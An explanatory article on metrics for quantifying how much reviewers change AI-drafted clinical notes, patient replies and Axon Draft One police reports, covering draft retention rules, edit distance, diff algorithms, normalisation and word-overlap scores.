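# Metrics for quantifying how much reviewers change AI-drafted documents

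## How an AI draft becomes a signed document, and which versions are kept

Edit metrics measure how much a person changed an AI-drafted document before signing or sending it. Hospitals, software vendors and researchers use them to judge how good the drafts are and to find out whether the people responsible for the documents review them. One number often cannot do both, because when a doctor signs a drafted note unchanged, the draft may have been excellent or the doctor may not have read it.

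The workflow is much the same across professions. Software turns a recording or a message into a draft, and a professional reads, revises and signs it. The signed document counts as the signer's own account, so the signer is responsible for any errors in it, such as a wrong dose or a misquoted witness.

In medicine, the draft is often a visit note. Software called an ambient scribe records the visit and drafts the note from the conversation. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two such products at the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* The software there delivers its draft in sections (history of the present illness, assessment and plan, physical exam, results), and the clinician decides which to insert into the electronic health record. Most scribes cannot read the patient's chart, so the clinician has to catch a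 misspelled name even when the chart has the correct spelling.

Clinics also use AI to draft replies to patient portal messages, the written questions that patients send through a clinic's website or app. The clinician can start from the draft or write a reply from scratch. Sending the reply takes the place of a signature.

Police reports are the third case. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes a report narrative from an officer's camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer can request a draft five minutes after the recording stops. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether anyone was arrested, and picks a length from about 200 to 800 words. Where the audio lacks a needed fact, the draft contains a bracketed placeholder for the officer to fill in. Before submitting the report or copying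 the text elsewhere, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and will testify to its accuracy if needed.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), its analysis of a bill on AI-written police reports, that officers are encouraged to narrate events aloud as they happen because the software uses the audio and not the video. Prosecutors rely on these reports when deciding on charges, and judges rely on them when deciding on release before trial, so a mistake that remains after review can put someone in jail.

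### Four quantities that an edit measure might describe

The question "how much did the reviewer change?" can refer to four different quantities, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Quantity | Meaning | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Text altered | Words added, removed, replaced or moved | The draft and the signed version |
| Errors corrected | False or missing statements in the draft that the reviewer put right | Both versions, plus an independent record of what happened |
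| Effort spent | Time and work that went into the revision | An audit log: the time-stamped record of what a user opened, typed and signed in a record system |
| Attention paid | How closely the reviewer read and checked the draft | No direct record; researchers have to infer it |

The amount of text a doctor changes does not reliably show how carefully they checked the draft or how many errors they corrected. A doctor might spend four minutes checking a note against the recording, find nothing wrong and sign it unchanged. Another might turn a long paragraph into a bullet list, which changes a lot of text but may correct nothing. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often made this kind of edit, and that they also moved passages between sections and cut duplicated material.

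Attention is the hardest part of review to observe. Agencies using Draft One can turn on a crude test that plants absurd sentences in the draft, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks submission until the officer removes them. An officer can pass by skimming for nonsense, so passing doesn't show that the officer compared the plausible sentences with the recording.

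A substantive edit changes what a document says in a way that could matter clinically or legally. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" in a draft to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). A stylistic edit changes wording, format or order but keeps the meaning, as when a clinician shortens "right arm" to "R arm". These edits look similar in a word count because the first replaces two words and the second replaces one, but only the first could affect the patient's dose.

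A retained error is an error in the draft that remains in the signed document. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounted testimony that an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient had mentioned pine needles in their yard. If a clinician signs a note containing that description, it becomes a retained error, and comparing the draft with the signed note will not reveal it because the description is the same in both.

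In a comparison cited by *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures may not apply to drafts that a language model composes from a conversation. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to recognise that something is missing.

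The line between substance and style is not always clear. Guo and colleagues classed edits such as a clinician changing "due to" to "likely due to" under language and style, but this edit is substantive under the definition given above. It makes a firm claim about cause tentative, which could matter to the next doctor and to a court.

A substantive edit does not always correct an error. An officer who fills in a placeholder with the colour of a car adds a fact that the software could not have included, because nobody said it aloud. A clinician may also change a correct statement into a wrong one. Guo and colleagues counted the changes clinicians made, but did not check whether the drafts or the finished notes were clinically correct. They also had neither the audio nor the clinicians' own explanations, so it is unknown how many of the changes were corrections.

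### The draft-final pair, and how it goes wrong

Every measure of altered text compares a draft-final pair, which consists of the AI's draft and the version the reviewer signed or sent. A program lines up the two texts and marks the differences. The Irvine study used 314 pairs of note sections from 200 notes by 73 clinicians, and the program found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The result depends heavily on which two texts the analyst compares.

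Choosing which draft to compare with the signed report is difficult because there may be several. In Draft One, an officer can press "Shorter" or "Longer", add details and have the software rewrite the narrative, or discard the draft and start again. Suppose the first draft is 200 words and the officer asks for a longer one, which runs to 600. If the analyst compares the signed report with the first draft, about 400 words written by the software will be counted as the officer's additions. Axon advises officers to discard a draft when revising it would take longer than writing the narrative themselves. An analysis of only the drafts officers kept will therefore leave out the worst ones and overstate the software's quality.

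Some of the reviewer's work also happens before the draft exists. Draft One asks officers for additional details, spoken or typed, and works them into the narrative. Axon tells officers that this will save time later because the draft will need fewer revisions. Comparing the draft with the signed report cannot reveal this contribution, because it is already in the draft. Draft One does not store the details, but its audit trail records whether the officer supplied any.

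Changes to an ambient scribe's draft are harder to measure because physicians may insert only some of its sections into the note. For example, a scribe might draft four sections of 100 words each, and the physician might insert one unchanged and write the other three by hand. Comparing the whole draft with the whole note would suggest that the physician discarded about three quarters of the AI's text, while comparing only the inserted section would suggest that the physician changed nothing. Both results are accurate, but the first reflects how much of the draft the physician used, and the second reflects how much the physician edited the inserted text.

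Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final notes section by section, which keeps hand-written sections from inflating the count. But this method leaves out any drafted section the clinician never inserted, because there is nothing to compare it with. A sentence that the clinician moved from the history into a separate social-history field can also look like a deletion, even though it is still in the note. The researchers sampled only notes in which clinicians had edited at least one drafted section, so their data cannot be used to measure how often clinicians leave drafts unchanged.

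Copying text between systems can separate an AI draft from its signed version. Many police departments keep their reports in a records system from another company, and officers paste the Draft One narrative into it. Any later edits happen outside Draft One. Officers can also copy up to half the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks them to sign the acknowledgement. The same problem occurs in medicine. *For the record* describes a comparison of ambient tools in which most products required clinicians to copy and paste the draft into the health record. The draft and the signed version are then stored in different systems, and someone has to match them.

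Analysts also need to set a cut-off date for the final version. Clinicians usually correct a signed note by attaching a dated addendum, which leaves the original text in place. If an analyst treats the first signed version as final, a mistake the clinician notices a week later counts as a retained error. If the analyst includes addenda, some of the new text will reflect test results or events after the visit that are unrelated to the draft. Either choice is defensible, but analysts should state which they made. Authorship is a related question for police reports, because a supervisor reviews the report after the officer submits it and may ask for changes.

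Automatically inserted text can also distort the comparison. Draft One lets agencies add a standard header or footer to each narrative, which the software inserts after generating the draft. In a naive comparison, this text would count as the officer's writing.

Finally, the data may be missing. Hospitals often depend on the vendor for edit figures, and in the UC Davis pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the vendor could supply them for only 960 of 7,545 individual notes because of technical problems.

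### What Draft One keeps

Until late 2025, Draft One gave police departments no way to pair AI drafts with final reports. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported from public records and Axon's manuals that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. The draft was gone once the officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed.

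Axon deliberately chose not to keep the AI drafts. At a recorded roundtable, its product manager for generative AI said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. A colleague added that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every draft either. EFF rejected the comparison, arguing that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines text from the company's software and the officer that nobody can separate afterwards. EFF's review of the year later pointed out that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the AI for the contradictory passage, and that this would be hard to disprove without the draft.

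Some departments could not tell which reports had started as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of such reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, but only because it required a disclosure line in each one and could search for those words. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's users, so this gap has narrowed.

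Since 1 January 2026, California has required an agency whose officers use AI to create an official report to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report itself. The requirement is in California *Penal Code section 13663*, which was created by Senate Bill 524 and signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 10 October 2025. The statute defines the first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". The report must name the AI program and carry a prominent disclosure, and the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

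California's original bill would have made agencies keep every draft and interim version, according to the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group. The group said it had pressed for the narrower text, KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reports. Utah also passed a law on AI-written police reports in 2025. According to EFF, Utah's law requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification of accuracy, and California's also requires agencies to keep the first draft.

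At the time, Draft One could not satisfy the California rule. When Newsom signed the bill, EFF said Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using it. That month, the Fresno police told KVPR they were working with their vendor on a way to store first drafts. Axon changed the product. Axon (2025) listed draft retention as a new feature in its release notes for November and December, limited it to state and local police in the United States, and scheduled the update for 11 December, three weeks before the law took effect.

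Draft retention is off by default because, Axon says, it did not want the software to store drafts automatically before an agency had updated its own policies and retention schedules. Once an administrator turns it on, authorised users can download the original drafts as plain text, filtered by officer or by recording. EFF's year-end account of Draft One as a product that erases its drafts is therefore still accurate for any agency that has left retention off. A California agency that leaves it off breaks the law unless it saves its first drafts some other way.

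Even if an agency has turned retention on, a second setting can automatically delete each draft once the agency has deleted all the recordings behind it. That could be too early, because the statute requires the agency to keep the draft for as long as it keeps the report, which may be longer than it keeps the footage. Axon warns agencies in that position not to use automatic deletion.

Draft One's new feature saves the unedited draft as the officer saw it before inserting it into the report, but none of the later edited versions. Anyone who wants to measure the editing has to get the signed report from the department's records system. It is unclear from Axon's guide which text the software saves when an officer has lengthened or regenerated the draft, and this matters because the statute refers to the "initial" document. The law also requires an audit trail, but the trail only has to identify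 the person who used the AI and the footage behind the report, not when or for how long the officer typed. An analyst with both texts can therefore measure what changed between draft and signature, but can't tell from them how long the officer spent on the review.

Axon's *FAQ* (June 2025) describes a project in which a language model compares Draft One drafts with the reports officers submitted and summarises the edits, after removing personal information. Axon may keep the summaries for up to seven years, though agencies can withdraw. A later project uses pairs of drafts and finished reports to learn each agency's preferred style, and Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* says the company will delete the temporary copies within six hours. Axon therefore had a process for studying how officers edited its drafts in the month before EFF's investigation, while the officers' own departments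 had no saved drafts to compare.

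## Edit distance: counting changed characters and words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The version that counts characters is called Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. Edit distance is now a common way to measure edits to AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and listed edit distance and message length among the usual measures.

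Suppose an AI-drafted note contains the sentence "Continue metoprolol 50 mg daily." (Metoprolol is a drug for high blood pressure and heart conditions.) The sentence has 32 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and five words. One clinician changes 50 to 25, which halves the dose. Another keeps the meaning but rewrites the sentence as "Keep taking metoprolol 50 mg each day."

### Character distance

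A program finds the distance by filling in a table. The cell D(i, j) holds the distance between the first i characters of the draft and the first j characters of the final text. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and for the same reason D(0, j) = j. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a character of the draft
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a character of the final text
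- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if one replaces the other

For the dose change, the table only has to cover the digits, because the rest of the sentence matches at no cost.

| | (nothing) | 2 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **5** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **50** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell for "5" and "25" is 1 because inserting a 2 in front of the 5 is enough. The bottom right cell gives the answer, which is 2. Inserting the 2 and deleting the 0 takes two edits, and so does substituting both digits. The distance is 2 of 32 characters, or about 6%. The calculation does not require a record of which edits the clinician made.

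The rewording has an edit distance of 15, all from the two ends of the sentence, because "metoprolol 50 mg" in the middle is unchanged. Turning "Continue" into "Keep taking" takes 9 edits, and the shortest sequence of edits keeps only the letters t, i and n. Turning "daily" into "each day" takes 6, and the shortest sequence keeps only the a and the y. A person would probably keep all three letters of "day", but that takes 7 edits, five to insert "each" and a space and two to delete "il".

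By this measure, the harmless rewording is more than seven times as large as the halved dose. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing with AI suggestions, gives a similar example from science. Correcting an experiment's temperature from "273 K" to "298 K" changes two characters, but the writer may have to check the laboratory records to confirm it.

### Word-level diff

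Many studies compare words instead of characters. The Irvine study of ambient scribe notes used a word-level version of an algorithm that Myers designed for comparing files in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (1986). Git, the version-control system, uses Myers's algorithm by default to produce a "diff", which shows the differences between two versions of a file.

The algorithm treats the comparison as a route across a grid, with the draft's words along the top and the final text's words down the side. A step right deletes a word of the draft, and a step down inserts a word of the final text. Where the two words match, a diagonal step keeps the word and doesn't count as an edit. The shortest edit script is the route from the top left corner to the bottom right with the fewest steps right and down.

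Myers's search is greedy: it slides along free diagonals as far as it can before paying for an edit. For the dose change, it runs like this:

1. With no edits, it slides through "Continue" and "metoprolol" and stops, because "50" and "25" differ.
2. With one edit, it can delete "50" or insert "25". Neither lets it slide any further.
3. With two edits, it has done both. It then slides through "mg" and "daily" to the corner and stops.

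The script therefore has length 2. In general the length is N + M − 2L, where N and M are the numbers of words in the two texts and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. For the rewording, that gives 5 + 7 − 2 × 3 = 6.

Myers's method uses only insertions and deletions. Software that reports "replacements" adds that label afterwards, when a deletion and an insertion fall in the same place. Guo and colleagues counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in the Irvine notes, so nearly half of the changes were replacements. Analysts should state whether they count swapping "Continue" for "Keep taking" as one change, two or three, since all three are defensible.

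The same pair of texts can have several shortest edit scripts. *The Myers diff algorithm* (2017), a step-by-step guide for programmers, lists four for one pair of short strings, each with five edits but keeping different letters. Clinical notes often repeat words, so this can happen in them too. If a clinician deletes "no cough," from "no fever, no cough, no chills", a greedy diff will match the second "no" and mark "cough, no" as deleted. The number of deleted words is correct, but anyone classifying the edit from the marked words sees a fragment that the clinician never selected.

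### Characters and words rank edits differently

The table below compares four changes to the metoprolol sentence. The first two columns count a substitution as one edit, and the third gives the length of Myers's script.

| Edit | Characters | Words | Word insertions plus deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50" becomes "25" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Continue" becomes "Stop" | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| "50 mg" becomes "50mg" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
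| "Keep taking metoprolol 50 mg each day." | 15 | 4 | 6 |

Changing "50 mg" to "50mg" is a smaller edit than halving the dose when measured in characters, but a larger one when measured in words, because it removes two words from the draft and adds a new one. Character counts depend on how words are spelled. Word counts give every word the same weight, even "Stop", which reverses the instruction. In both word columns, the two harmless edits score higher than the two that change the patient's treatment.

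Some researchers count larger units, such as sentences. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 pairs of drafted and final note sections by sentence, and found 216,199 dropped sentences, 165,939 new ones and 52,542 replaced ones. By this measure, the halved dose and the rewording each count as one replaced sentence. Replacements made up only 12% of these changes, compared with 47% in the smaller Irvine sample. The samples differ, but the choice of unit may also explain part of the gap, because a program can easily count a heavily rewritten sentence as one dropped and one new.

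*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares content instead of characters. It splits an expert's reply into sentences and has a language model look for matching content in the AI's draft. Content missing from the draft counts as an expected addition, and surplus content in the draft counts as an expected deletion. Rewording should therefore not count as an edit, provided the model recognises it. The result predicts what a clinician would change rather than measuring actual edits.

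### Dividing by length

An edit distance of 300 characters can mean a rewrite of a short message or a light edit of a long note. Analysts therefore divide the distance by a text length to get a normalised edit distance. They must choose which length to use, and the choice has little effect for small edits but a large one for long deletions and additions.

In the third row of this table, the draft has 320 characters and the clinician deletes everything except the metoprolol sentence. In the fourth row, the draft contains only the metoprolol sentence and the clinician adds 288 characters to it.

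| Edit | Distance | Divided by draft | Divided by final text | Divided by longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 25 | 2 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Rewording | 15 | 47% | 39% | 39% |
| Long deletion | 288 | 90% | 900% | 90% |
| Long addition | 288 | 900% | 90% | 90% |

Dividing by the final text's length gives a very large percentage when a reviewer deletes a lot, and dividing by the draft's length does the same when a reviewer adds a lot. A few such notes can dominate an average. Dividing by the longer text's length avoids this because the distance can't exceed that length, so the result is always between 0 and 100%. But the last two rows then get the same score, even though the AI wrote far too much in one and left out nearly everything in the other. Reporting added and deleted characters separately shows the difference.

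Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, divided character distance by the length of the longer text. Their comparison of AI-written and physician-written summaries was statistically significant on this normalised measure but not in raw characters. Some vendors report the words that were kept instead of the words that changed, and that figure also needs a stated denominator.

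Normalisation also gives a small correction a lower score in a longer document. The halved dose is a 6% change in a one-sentence draft and a 0.06% change in a 3,200-character note, though the patient gets the same wrong dose if the clinician misses it. The average across documents also depends on how it is calculated. If a clinician corrects the dose in the one-sentence draft and signs the long note unchanged, the mean of the two percentages is about 3%, but the total distance divided by the total length is 0.06%.

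When a draft goes through several versions, as police narratives in Draft One can, the change from first to last should be no greater than the sum of the changes at each stage. Plain edit distance has this property, called the triangle inequality. Fisman, Grogin and Margalit (2022) point out in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* that dividing edit distance by the length of the longer text, the shorter text or both combined can violate this inequality.

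In a contrived example, someone changes "aspirin daily" to "aspirin daily aspirin", and then to "daily aspirin". Each stage changes one word in three, so the stages add up to 67%, but comparing the first version directly with the last gives two edits in a two-word text, or 100%. Fisman and colleagues proved that this problem disappears if the analyst divides the number of edits by the length of the edit path, which includes the words left alone, and picks the path with the lowest ratio. Here that path deletes "aspirin", keeps "daily" and inserts "aspirin", which is two edits in three steps, or 67%. The problem affects analysts who add up percentages across versions, but not those who only compare one draft with one signed version.

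### Moved text, templates and formatting

Neither Levenshtein distance nor Myers's diff has an operation for moving text. Suppose the draft reads "Continue metoprolol 50 mg daily. Return in six weeks." and the clinician puts the return visit first. No word has changed, but a word-level diff shows four deletions and four insertions in a nine-word text. When two passages swap places, the diff always deletes and reinserts the shorter one, even if the clinician moved the longer one. If a clinician drags a 200-word paragraph above a 50-word one, the diff shows 50 words deleted and 50 inserted.

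How a metric handles moved text matters for clinical notes because clinicians in the Irvine study often moved material between sections. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) describe an older remedy from machine translation, the 2006 measure translation edit rate, which treats moving a block of words as a single operation. Their own remedy uses file compression. The compressor reads a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each the longest stretch that has already appeared. They place the final text after the draft and count how many phrases it adds. A moved paragraph adds very few because it has already appeared in the draft.

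In the test, four experts each corrected 200 AI-written answers to accounting questions while a timer ran. Editing time had a correlation of 0.71 with compression distance and 0.68 with Levenshtein distance, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The gap widened to 0.81 for compression distance and 0.59 for Levenshtein when the comparison also included the reference text that the experts could see and paste from. Clinicians can also paste from the chart, so a large count of changed characters may reflect a few seconds of copying.

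Template text, such as Draft One's standard headers, also inflates the count. If the record system adds a standard 60-word statement below the metoprolol sentence and the clinician changes 50 to 25, the word count is 61, but the clinician changed only one of those words. Automatic formatting also inflates the count. If a system displays the drug as "Metoprolol 50 MG", it changes three characters in two words, which is more than the dose change on either count. Replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones counts too, though few readers would notice. Guo and colleagues do not report how many of their insertions came from templates, so the size of the problem in real notes is unclear.

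Analysts can remove known template text and standardise capitals and spacing before comparing the two versions. They need to be careful with punctuation, because if the cleaning step removes full stops, "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" become the same text and a reviewer's tenfold dose correction counts as no change.

### What the minimum leaves out

Edit distance counts the fewest changes needed to turn the draft into the final text, which may be far fewer than the reviewer made. A clinician might add "hold if pulse is below 50" to the metoprolol sentence, then reconsider and delete it. Another might change the dose to 25, check the chart and change it back. The distance is zero in both cases, as it is for any sentence left unchanged, however carefully the reviewer checked it.

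Edit distance should therefore track typing effort more closely than thinking effort, and the evidence supports this. Devatine and Abraham also analysed records of five professional translators correcting machine translations. For each translator, Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.91 with keystrokes, but only 0.55 to 0.73 with editing time. In a set of writing logs, Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.587 between edit distance and editing time. Their own measure, which uses a language model to weight factual corrections more heavily than surface changes, reached 0.686. Both studies timed people who were making changes, so they provide little evidence about how long people spend on drafts they leave unchanged.

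Edit distance is even more weakly related to the quality of the draft. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 professional writers edited 1,057 AI-written paragraphs and scored each one before and after. They changed the worse paragraphs more, but the correlation between character distance and initial score was only −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The paragraphs were not clinical or legal documents, and the writers judged style more than fact.

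### Legal text

No study appears to measure how much lawyers change AI-drafted briefs or contracts before filing or signing them. The closest use of edit distance is in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), which tested whether language models could format citations by the *Bluebook*, the standard American guide to legal citation. When the most accurate model got a citation wrong, its answer was on average 21.1 character edits away from the correct one. The study compared the models' citations with known correct answers, not with lawyers' revisions.

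Amendments to statutes offer indirect evidence on whether larger legal edits are more important. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) took 759 questions from Thai court cases that cited statutes the legislature later amended. They gave language models either the text in force at the time or the amended text, and scored the answers out of 10. The amended text lowered the score by 0.45 on average when the amendment had changed the rule at issue. The score did not fall when only the wording had changed, and even large rewordings made almost no difference.

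Amendments that changed the rule tended to be longer, but the correlation between normalised Levenshtein distance and the loss in score was only 0.34. In one bankruptcy case, the legislature replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115". The rest of the provision stayed the same, but it no longer protected buyers whose purchases a court had revoked under section 114.

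## Retained-text ratios and word-overlap scores

Unlike edit distance, which counts changes, a retained-text ratio measures how much text a reviewer kept. A claim that clinicians "retain 90%" can mean that they kept 90% of the AI's draft, or that 90% of the signed note came from the draft. These two figures can differ widely because reviewers add text as well as remove it.

### Two ratios from one count

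Both ratios use K, the number of draft words that remain in the final text, which a program such as a word-level diff can count. D and F are the total word counts of the draft and the final text.

- Share of the draft that survived = K ÷ D
- Share of the final text that came from the draft = K ÷ F

K ÷ D, the share of the draft that survives review, stays at 100% if a reviewer only adds text. This makes it a poor guide to omissions, because reviewers repair them by adding words, and the ratio can be 100% however much the draft left out. K ÷ F, the share of the final text that came from the draft, stays at 100% if a reviewer only deletes text.

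### The Melbourne emergency department

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the word counts needed for both ratios. Doctors at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne could use an ambient scribe over four weeks in June and July 2025. Nine of the 40 consultants and 11 of the 23 trainees used it, for 248 patient visits. Each AI-drafted note in the health record began and ended with a line identifying it, so the researchers could match it to its draft.

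The software drafted 44,589 words (the paper's abstract gives 44,489). The doctors deleted 2,274 words and added 18,140. That leaves 42,315 words, or 95% of the draft. By the same counts, the final notes should contain 60,455 words, 70% of them from the draft.

The median draft had 168 words. The doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero, so at least half the notes kept every drafted word.

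Most of the additions seem to have filled gaps in the draft. The researchers used a language model to check whether the added information was already in the transcript of the visit, which could include the doctor's own dictation. The model found it there for 722 of 872 additions (83%), and for 147 of 154 in the "impression" section, where the doctor gives an overall judgement of the case. These figures depend on the model correctly recognising when differently worded passages mean the same thing.

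However, the paper's totals do not add up. It reports 54,140 words in the final notes, 6,315 fewer than the number drafted, minus those deleted, plus those added. Akhlaghi and colleagues do not explain the gap, though they say their automatic comparison may have introduced minor inaccuracies. The table shows both ratios under four assumptions about which count is wrong.

| Count assumed to be wrong | Share of draft that survived | Share of final text from the draft |
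|---|---|---|
| Words in the final notes | 95% | 70% |
| Words added | 95% | 78% |
| Words deleted | 81% | 66% |
| Words drafted | 94% | 66% |

In every case, the share of the final text that came from the draft is well below the share of the draft that survived.

The mismatch also affects the study's main result, a saving of 7.1 hours of documentation. The researchers estimated this saving rather than timing the doctors. They estimated how long an average typist would need to type the final notes in full, then subtracted the estimated time to generate, read and edit the drafts. Depending on which count is wrong, the saving could be about two hours larger or smaller. The lead author advises NexusMD.ai, which supplied the software, and three other authors hold senior posts there. The researchers say that the company did not influence the study.

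### The vendor's ratio at UC Davis

In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor of the ambient scribe used another formula, which *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives as:

Share retained = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final note)

A word edit adds, deletes or replaces one word. Speech-recognition researchers use the same formula to score a transcript against the words people spoke.

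The formula is equivalent to (K − X) ÷ F, where X is the number of words the reviewer deleted without replacing them. It gives the share of the final text that came from the draft, minus a penalty for these deletions. The result is negative when X is greater than K. The table applies all three formulas to the metoprolol sentence and to two edits of a 100-word draft.

| Edit | K ÷ D | K ÷ F | Vendor's ratio |
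|---|---|---|---|
| Dose changed from 50 to 25 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sentence reworded, same meaning | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| 100-word draft cut to 30 words | 30% | 100% | −133% |
| 100 words added to a 100-word draft | 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, the clinician deleted 70 words and the final note has 30, so the formula gives 1 − 70/30, or about −1.33. If the clinician had cut the draft to 50 words, the ratio would be zero, even though the AI wrote every word of the final note. Dividing by the length of the longer text, as Small and colleagues did with characters, avoids negative results.

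UC Davis converted the vendor's figures into the percentage of words changed, which the paper describes as the percentage of "AI-generated words" that physicians changed. That description is inaccurate because the denominator is the final note. In the last row of the table, the formula gives 50% changed even though the clinician altered none of the AI's words. The highest figure reported for a single note is exactly 100%, although the formula can give higher values. Either no physician deleted more than they kept, or the vendor capped the results.

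### What the UC Davis pilot found

The pilot ran in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered, most of them in family practice or internal medicine, and used the scribe for 7,545 notes. The number per physician ranged from 10 to 809.

The hospital asked each physician to check about 20 of their own drafts for errors. Most checked fewer, and the total came to 356. For each draft, the physician answered four questions:

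- Did it leave out something the physician would have included?
- Did it contain something nobody had discussed?
- Did it include real information from the visit by accident, or attribute it to the wrong person?
- Did it show bias that could lead to unfair treatment of a patient?

The physician then rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds.

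Omissions were the most common problem, appearing in 18% of the rated notes. Invented content appeared in 11.5%, accidental inclusions in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, contained an error rated 4 or 5. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another wrongly said the patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Physicians also gave a 4 to a wrong medication dose in the treatment plan.

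The vendor supplied edit figures for 960 individual notes. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and half the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes, or 14.9%, unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

In the pilot, the specialties with the worst drafts did not edit the most, as we would expect them to if physicians had edited mainly to correct errors. The quality scores in the table are out of 4, and a draft lost 0.2 points for each level of severity in each of the four error categories.

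| Specialty | Rated notes | Lowest quality score | Notes with edit data | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 182 | 1.8 | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 1.4 | 364 | 9.5% |
| Paediatrics | 18 | 3.0 | 4 | 22.4% |
| Otolaryngology | 26 | 4.0 | 21 | 34.4% |

Ear, nose and throat specialists edited their notes the most, yet all 26 of their rated drafts received full marks. The paper does not report why they made these edits, but they may have preferred a different format or added examination findings they had not said aloud.

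This comparison is weak evidence, because only three otolaryngologists took part and the 21 notes with edit data may not be among the 26 they rated. Full marks also don't rule out errors with a severity of 0, such as advice the clinician never gave but that posed negligible risk. Physicians judged drafts of their own visits, so a strict physician and a lenient one could give similar drafts different scores.

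The paper does not compare ratings and edits for individual notes, so it is unknown whether physicians corrected the serious errors they reported, or whether any of the 143 unedited notes had serious errors. UC Davis says it is now studying how the vendor's figures correlate with physicians' ratings.

### ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1

Many studies use word-overlap scores, such as ROUGE and BLEU, instead of a vendor's ratio. Researchers developed ROUGE to evaluate automatic summaries and BLEU to evaluate machine translation. For both, they compared the computer's text with a reference text, usually one a person had written.

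ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 count single words that the two texts share. For each distinct word, the program takes the smaller of its two counts, so if "pain" appears three times in the draft and once in the final note, that is one match. ROUGE-1 divides the total matches by the number of words in the reference, as in the formula in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*. BLEU-1 divides the total matches by the number of words in the other text, and lowers the score if that text is shorter than the reference.

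When the draft is the reference, ROUGE-1 estimates how much of the draft was kept, and BLEU-1 estimates how much of the final text came from the draft. When the final text is the reference, the two scores swap meanings. A ROUGE-1 score for a draft-final pair is hard to interpret unless the study states which text was the reference.

Some studies use the name ROUGE-1 for a different calculation. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* compared 64 draft-final pairs from KidsAbility, a Canadian therapy provider, and defined ROUGE-1 as an F1 score, which combines both ratios into 2K ÷ (D + F). For the reworded metoprolol sentence, ROUGE-1 can be 60%, 43% or 50%, depending on which text is the reference and which version of the score is used.

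ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 have the same numerator, so one can be much higher than the other only if the two texts being compared differ greatly in length. But Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, reported a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58 and a median BLEU-1 of 0.01 for a group of Dutch messages whose drafts had a median length of 50 words and whose final replies had a median length of 37. Their software may have calculated something other than simple word overlap.

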